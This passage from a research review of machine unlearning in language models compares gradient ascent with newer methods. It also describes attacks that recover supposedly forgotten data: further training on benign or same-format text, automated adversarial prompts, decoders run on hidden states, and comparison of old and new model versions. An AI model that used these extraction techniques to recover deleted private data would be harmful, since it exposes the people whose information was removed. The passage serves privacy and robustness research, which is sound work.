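Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, include two co-authors of the 2022 paper, Sungmin Cha and Moontae Lee. They used the softmax derivation above to criticize gradient ascent, and proposed the inverted hinge loss as a replacement. For each token it is

$$L_{\mathrm{IHL}} = 1 + p_x - \max_{v \neq x} p_v$$

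Minimizing this loss lowers the true token's probability and raises the runner-up's. The loss lies between 0 and 2. In the three-token example, the gradient on the true token's score has a magnitude of 0.16 when that token's probability is 0.90, and only 0.02 when it is 0.01. With gradient ascent, the magnitude at 0.01 would be 0.99.

The inverted hinge loss relies on the next most likely token being a good replacement for the memorized one. In ordinary prose, that token usually keeps the sentence fluent, but in a list of contact details, it could come from another person's entry.

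Cha and colleagues repeated the 2022 test with 32 passages and the same forgetting thresholds, using Wikipedia text as the retain set. The table shows perplexity on the Pile, with the dialogue score in brackets, when all weights could change.

| Weights | Before | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | Inverted hinge loss with retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 17.8 (9.4) | 577.8 (2.6) | 54.2 (5.9) | 18.1 (10.3) |
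| 1.3B | 11.5 (11.5) | 15.8 (8.5) | 10.8 (12.7) | 11.0 (12.5) |
| 2.7B | 10.4 (11.5) | 17.9 (11.1) | 17.9 (12.7) | 10.7 (12.9) |

For the smallest model, the retain set accounts for most of the improvement, from 578 to 54, and the new loss accounts for the rest. At 1.3 billion weights, however, gradient difference did about as well as the hinge loss on both measures, and plain ascent had the highest classification accuracy (49.7%, compared with 48.4% for the other two).

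Cha and colleagues also wanted to reduce the computation needed for unlearning by freezing the model and training only small added matrices (LoRA). With about 1% of the weights trainable, models forgot too slowly under the hinge loss, and the 1.3B model still missed the MA threshold after 20 epochs. Their full method, LoKU, initializes the added matrices from the parts of the model that matter most for the forget set and least for the retain set. With LoKU, the 1.3B model fell below both thresholds in 13 epochs, with a perplexity of 14.7.

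Other bounded objectives include an explicit end point. *H2DF* (2026) sets a target range for the loss on each forgotten text. Its update is close to gradient ascent when the loss is far below the range, weakens inside the range, and can reverse above it. For news articles, the target is the loss on comparable articles outside the training data, so every update uses something like the 2022 forgetting threshold. *BLADE* (2026) makes the model less certain about the next token until its uncertainty reaches a chosen fraction of the maximum, where the gradient is exactly zero.

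### Does ascent move the model in the right direction?

Gentler gradient ascent helps only if its updates move the model towards one retrained without the forget set. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) argues that they often don't, because the forget and retain sets are statistically dependent.

The argument begins with a forget set drawn at random from the training data. A model retrained without it would treat it like any other new data, so its accuracy there should be about the same as on a test set. For a forget set of $|F|$ examples, the probability that the two accuracies differ by $\epsilon$ or more is at most

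$$2e^{-2|F|\epsilon^2}$$

A method that keeps making the model worse on the forget set moves it away from a model retrained without that data. Because the forget set resembles the rest of the data, accuracy on the test set also falls.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues analysed logistic regression with non-random forget sets, using gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training examples share a feature, and 4 of the 100 examples in the forget set have it. After deletion, 46 of 900 examples have the feature, so its share rises from 5% to 5.1%, and retraining gives it slightly more weight. The combined method subtracts the forget set's 4% from the retain set's 5.1%, which leaves 1.1%, so the weight shrinks. The model moves in the wrong direction from the first step, so stopping early cannot help. In a further toy example, later training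 on the retain set cannot repair the damage either, because the model has settled into a worse solution.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues experimented on image classifiers. Most runs either left the model almost unchanged or broke it. When the forget set was just 10 random images, some runs seemed to succeed, but this required knowing the right learning rate and stopping time in advance. They warn that picking the best of many runs afterwards creates an illusion of forgetting.

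The argument is much weaker for a few memorized passages in a huge training collection. If each passage counts as one example, the bound for 32 passages and a difference of 10 percentage points is 1.05, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 5% takes about 185 examples. Gradient ascent can also reduce accuracy further on memorized passages before it overshoots. GPT-Neo predicted their tokens far more accurately than those of unseen text, so lowering that accuracy moves the model towards the retrained one until it reaches the threshold. An image classifier is usually accurate on new images too, so it overshoots much sooner.

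But dependence still matters for such passages, because they share grammar, formats and common words with the rest of the training data. This is consistent with the damage from unlearning 128 passages at once. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also note that examples unlearn at different rates, which is a problem for any stopping rule that uses a group average, as the 2022 rule did. They acknowledge that their proofs cover simple models and that results could be better in complex ones.

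Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) describe a different problem in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* In their mathematical model, a model retrained after a tiny share of the data is deleted learns a feature that the original model never had. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the same balance of features, but it can need nearly as much optimization as retraining, which would cancel its savings in computation. They constructed the data so that the deleted group exactly cancelled that feature in the rest, and a few memorized passages are unlikely to cancel a feature this way.

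### Repairs, replacements and current use

Pang and colleagues' smoothed gradient ascent mixes each forget example with several harmless ones, either similar retain-set examples or answers written by another model. A smoothing rate sets the mixture, and at a rate of zero the method is plain gradient ascent. On TOFU's 1% task, the best rate raised forget quality from 0.054 to 0.405 for OPT-2.7B and from 0.054 to 0.097 for Phi-1.5B. For Llama-2-7B, no rate beat plain ascent, which scored 0.007. Pang and colleagues tried nine rates and highlight the best, so the gains may partly reflect choosing the best run after seeing the results.

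Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, avoid ascent entirely. They first train the model to memorize the forget set even better, while holding its predictions on the retain set steady. Then they move the weights in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{forget}} = \theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{original}} - \theta_{\text{memorized}})$$

If memorizing raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, $\alpha = 4$ gives 0.42. The method assumes that the model responds roughly linearly to small changes in its weights, so that reversing the change made by memorizing causes forgetting. On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, the best forget quality was 0.063, at $\alpha = 4$, barely above the 0.05 threshold. Gradient ascent reached 0.014 and NPO 0.007, both with slightly lower utility. At $\alpha = 8$, forget quality fell to 0.032.

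Researchers now use plain gradient ascent mainly as a baseline. Cha and colleagues called it a standard baseline in 2024, and their tests still used the 2022 paper's measures of forgetting. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) calls plain ascent "a degenerate boundary case, not a method" and excludes it from a comparison of 14 methods because it reduced utility to zero.

Gradient ascent can still compete with other methods when the developer keeps the updates very small. In *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models*, a study from Meta, Liu (2026) used learning rates of at most one millionth, capped the size of each update and trained only 0.14% of the weights. The model had learned private and harmless facts about invented people. Before unlearning, it correctly answered 19.5% of the private questions and 63.1% of the harmless ones. Gradient ascent lowered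 these scores to 5.4% and 61.1%. At a similar score on the private questions, the three alternatives tested, which subtracted weights or trained the model to refuse, kept only 48% to 53% on the harmless ones. The study did not include NPO among these alternatives. Reducing the private score to 0.7% lowered the harmless score to 48.9%, whereas a retrained model scored 0.3% on the private questions and 65.4% on the harmless ones.

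## Whether the data is gone: tests of gradient ascent unlearning

"Forgotten" can mean three things. The model may no longer output the passage when prompted. It may behave like a model retrained without the passage. Or the passage may be unrecoverable, even by training the model further or examining its internal states.

The 2022 forgetting threshold tests only the model's output. A model could score low on both extraction likelihood (EL) and memorization accuracy (MA) while its weights still held the text. Because the threshold comes from text the model never saw, it roughly approximates a comparison with a model retrained without the deleted data. But it compares averages, which hide the fact that a retrained model would predict some of the deleted passages much better than others.

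### Passages that the average hides

Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024), in *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, reran the original setup, applying gradient ascent to 32 extractable passages at a time with the same learning rate and stopping when average memorization accuracy (MA) reached the original threshold. In one run on GPT-Neo 1.3B, the average fell below the 33% threshold, but five passages still scored over 60% and eight scored under 10%. The unlearning would have done little for a person whose address was in one of those five passages.

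The researchers then counted the passages that ended below 15% or above 60%, and proposed selective gradient ascent to reduce that number. After each pass, this method computes a memorization score for each passage and applies ascent only to those above 70%. Once no passage is above 70%, it applies ascent only to whichever passage scores highest, until the average reaches the threshold. The table gives averages over five forget sets of 32 passages.

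| Weights | Outside 15–60%, plain ascent | Outside 15–60%, selective | Dialogue F1, plain | Dialogue F1, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 9.0 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| 1.3B | 9.4 | 2.2 | 10.4 | 11.2 |
| 2.7B | 11.6 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 9.7 |

Selective ascent took about a quarter to a half longer, but still only minutes. Its advantage was smaller for larger forget sets. With 256 passages, 8.4 ended outside the range, compared with 11.6 for plain ascent. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou chose the range themselves. Some unseen passages would also fall outside it, because a model can predict a standard legal notice far better than a list of part numbers. The ideal count is therefore probably above zero.

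A very low score is also a problem, because too much ascent can reveal that a passage was deleted. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou built a membership test that compares the model's loss on a passage with its average loss on copies with some words replaced by another language model. The two losses should be similar for text the model never saw. The loss on the original is much lower if the model memorized the passage and much higher after too much ascent, so the test flags a large difference in either direction.

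On GPT-Neo 1.3B, the test correctly identified 60% of the training passages before unlearning and 90% afterwards, with no false positives either time. But the training passages were 128 Enron emails and the comparison texts were 128 chat dialogues from a different dataset, so the test may partly have separated emails from chats. Emails the model had never seen would have made a fairer comparison. The test also requires the full text of the passage, so it can reveal that a developer deleted a particular email, but it can't reveal the email's contents to someone who lacks them.

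### Comparison with a model that never saw the data

In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods* (2024), Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues tested whether gradient ascent brings a model close to a retrained one. They trained two copies of T5-base, a model with 220 million weights, to translate between English and German, one with the forget sets in its training data and one without. Some forget sets contained random strings of ten letters and digits, and others contained ordinary sentence pairs. Each set had 512 examples, which appeared 1, 10 or 100 times in the training data.

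One pass of plain gradient ascent over the random strings hardly affected translation quality. But the strings were still about half as surprising to the model as random strings it had never seen, so forgetting them would have taken more updates. The model forgot the ordinary sentence pairs within a single pass, and its translations quickly got worse. The copy trained without those sentences translated about as well as the original, so gradient ascent caused the damage, not the missing data.

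Baluta and colleagues traced the damage to the model also forgetting other training examples that resembled the forget set. Similar sentences from outside the training data were almost unaffected. After a full pass, the model's losses on the forgotten sentences had a very different distribution from the retrained copy's losses, although stopping earlier brought the two distributions closer.

This suggests that removing a password or an account number takes longer than removing a paragraph about someone's life, but does less damage to the model's other abilities. Jang and colleagues suspected something similar about structured text. The evidence is weak for large language models, since T5-base is a small translation model and real account numbers usually appear among ordinary words.

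### Relearning from harmless text

Passing an output test doesn't guarantee that the data will stay hidden. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained unlearned models a little further on text that did not contain the forgotten answers. They tested plain gradient ascent on Phi-1.5, Llama-2-7b-chat, Zephyr-7b-beta and Llama-3-8b, and all four models produced forgotten information again after the extra training.

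In one experiment, researchers had Llama-2-7b-chat memorize an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel and then unlearn it by gradient ascent. After further training on general facts about the main characters, written by GPT-4, the model reproduced much more of the excerpt than it had right after unlearning. In a second experiment, Phi-1.5 unlearned ten of TOFU's invented authors. The researchers then trained it on part of the forget set, leaving out everything that mentioned one particular book by each author. When the unlearning had been light, the model named the missing book in more than 70% of cases. More unlearning made recovery harder, but it also does more damage to the model.

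Hu and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent makes each token less likely but leaves the associations between tokens in place. They illustrated this with lists of first names that included "Anthony" followed by "Mark". After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. Further training on lists that ended at "Anthony" brought "Mark" back every time if the pair had appeared seven times per list, in 23% of cases if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once. If they are right, a name and phone number that occur together in hundreds of email signatures would be easier to recover than a pair that occurs once.

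Hu and colleagues found that related text worked better than unrelated text. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic. They used plain ascent, NPO and a third method to make Llama-2-7b-chat forget the full names of TOFU authors. They then trained it either on other questions about the same authors or on questions that asked for different authors' full names in the same format as the forgotten questions.

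After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on questions about the same authors did not bring the names back, even though many of the questions contained them. Training on questions about other people restored the names within a few updates. Yoon and colleagues explain that ascent had suppressed the shared wording, such as "The full name of the author is", more than the names themselves, so the names returned when further training restored the wording. If this holds outside TOFU, a company that deletes one customer's record from a model could bring it back by training on other customers' records in the same format.

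Their remedy is to have GPT-4o rephrase the forget set in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of plain gradient ascent on the rephrased set, no names came back, and the model retained more information about the other authors. The method suits facts in a question-and-answer format but is harder to apply to a memorized passage when the goal is to remove its exact wording.

Some information also resurfaces in models that have not undergone unlearning. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found that an email address a model did not output soon after training on it could become extractable after further training on other text. This happened to 177 addresses across their runs. When they repeated the later training without text that contained matching names, all but 10 stayed hidden. So a failed extraction attack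 is weak evidence that information will stay hidden if the developer continues to train the model.

### Tests that put the data back

A relearning test overstates how much knowledge was left in the model if the extra training supplies the answers. Hu and colleagues criticize earlier studies for this, because they generally retrained models on the forgotten data itself. One of those studies retrained its model on the first three Harry Potter books, which directly answer some of the test questions.

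The problem also affects recent results on MUSE, a 2024 benchmark that includes BBC news articles. MUSE measures how closely a model, given the opening of an article, reproduces the rest (verbatim memory) and how well it answers questions about the news (knowledge). In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used MUSE to test several unlearning methods on Llama-2-7B, including gradient difference (ascent plus retain-set training) but not plain ascent. They then trained each unlearned model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. Scores run from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more forgetting.

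| Method | Verbatim memory | After relearning | Knowledge | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

Even before relearning, gradient difference lowered the model's knowledge of the news it was meant to keep by 13 points, from 55.2 to 42.0, but its knowledge of the forgotten news by only 10. After relearning, the model's verbatim score was well above the original model's. Text left over from before unlearning can't easily explain that, so the 75 relearning steps must have taught the model some of the articles again. The same is probably true to some extent of the other rows. A better test would give a retrained model the same 75 steps and count only the difference between the two models'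 scores.

In 2025, Chongyu Fan and colleagues proposed SAM, which adds a technique to NPO meant to stop small later changes to the weights from undoing the forgetting. In this test, it was practically no better than NPO alone after relearning. PARS, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, penalizes a model if a separate program can read the forgotten data from its internal states. It resisted relearning best, but verbatim memory still rose from almost none to 26.8.

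### Adversarial prompts

Some tests leave the model's weights unchanged and vary only the prompts. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, used a second language model to write and revise prompts designed to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reveal facts about two authors in the TOFU dataset. They tested NPO and three other methods that change the model, but not plain gradient ascent. The prompts succeeded in 72.8% to 84.3% of cases, depending on the method, compared with 87.5% before unlearning. Yet three of the four methods had a forget quality above 0.9.

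The two results conflict less than they appear to. With just 40 questions, a high forget quality shows only that the statistical test found no difference between the unlearned model and a retrained one. The attack success rates are also uncertain. An automated judge counted an attack as successful if its leakage score exceeded 0.2 out of 1, and a human who checked ten responses agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a wrong answer as a leak.

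Some correct answers may be guesses, too. In Gupta and colleagues' main example, the model is asked where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born and answers Kuwait City. A model that had never seen his biography might well guess the same from his name. Running the prompts on a retrained model would show how often that happens.

When the researchers translated the questions into seven other languages, only 3% of the answers counted as leaks. But that test measured word overlap, so it may have missed correct answers in other scripts.

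### Hidden states

A model turns its input into a series of internal vectors, called hidden states, and calculates the score of each possible next token from the last one. Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that a hidden state can contain information that never reaches the output. Suppose the model computes its scores as $WR + b$, where $R$ is the last hidden state, and suppose there is a direction $v$ for which

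$$Wv = \lambda\,(1, 1, \dots, 1)$$

Moving $R$ along $v$ then adds the same amount to every token's score. The softmax function cancels this change. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as scores of 7, 6 and 5. A model could therefore store a fact along $v$ that has no effect on what the model writes.

The proof shows that this can happen, so the researchers also looked for it in real models. They trained a small decoder on the hidden states at each layer of an unlearned model, using 80% of the forget set, and tested it on the other 20%. They used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B and Zephyr-7B-beta. They again did not test plain gradient ascent, but they did test gradient difference on Llama-2-7B and Zephyr-7B-beta. In most cases the decoder recovered more than the model's output revealed. When asked what year a television presenter had hosted a party, a Llama-2-7B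 model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the decoder on one of its later layers gave the correct year, 2005.

The decoder's training may account for part of this. Training a decoder on most of TOFU's questions about an author probably helps it answer the rest. As with relearning, the test lacks a comparison with the same decoder on a retrained model. The results are good evidence that unlearned models keep traces of the data, but they don't show how much remains.

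### Problems that exact unlearning shares

Retraining without the forget set removes that data from the new model, but it can expose other people's data. Jang and colleagues had left open whether this happens in language models. Borkar and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion weights) on Wikipedia text with email addresses inserted once each. They extracted as many addresses as they could with 25,000 prompts, deleted those from the data and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model. The same prompts then extracted addresses that had not come out before. After four rounds of deletion, no more appeared.

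Deleting a random tenth of the addresses had a similar effect. Five models retrained on the full data each revealed fewer new addresses than the models retrained after a deletion, so chance differences between training runs don't explain the effect. The newly exposed addresses were relatively easy for the original model to predict, so they were probably close to extractable from the start. Borkar and colleagues did not test gradient ascent or any other approximate method.

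The other problem arises when someone has kept the old model. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, compared models before and after exact unlearning. A token that the old model predicts much more strongly than the new one is likely to come from the deleted text. They assumed that the attacker knows the first part of each passage and wants the rest. With Phi-1.5 and news articles from MUSE, the new model alone completed 0.4% of the passages exactly, the old model alone 10.1%, and the two together 22.4%. For Llama-2-7B, which had memorized more, adding the new model raised the rate only from 38.4% to 43.8%.

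The old model is the greater danger in both cases, and no unlearning method can remove copies that people have already downloaded. But deletion made the leak worse for anyone who had both versions. Wu and colleagues tried to hide the difference between the versions by adding unrelated text to the retraining data. Even ten times as much text as they had deleted reduced the recovery rate only slightly. Adding random noise during retraining worked better, but with enough noise to cancel the attacker's advantage, the model was barely better on the retained articles than before it trained on them.
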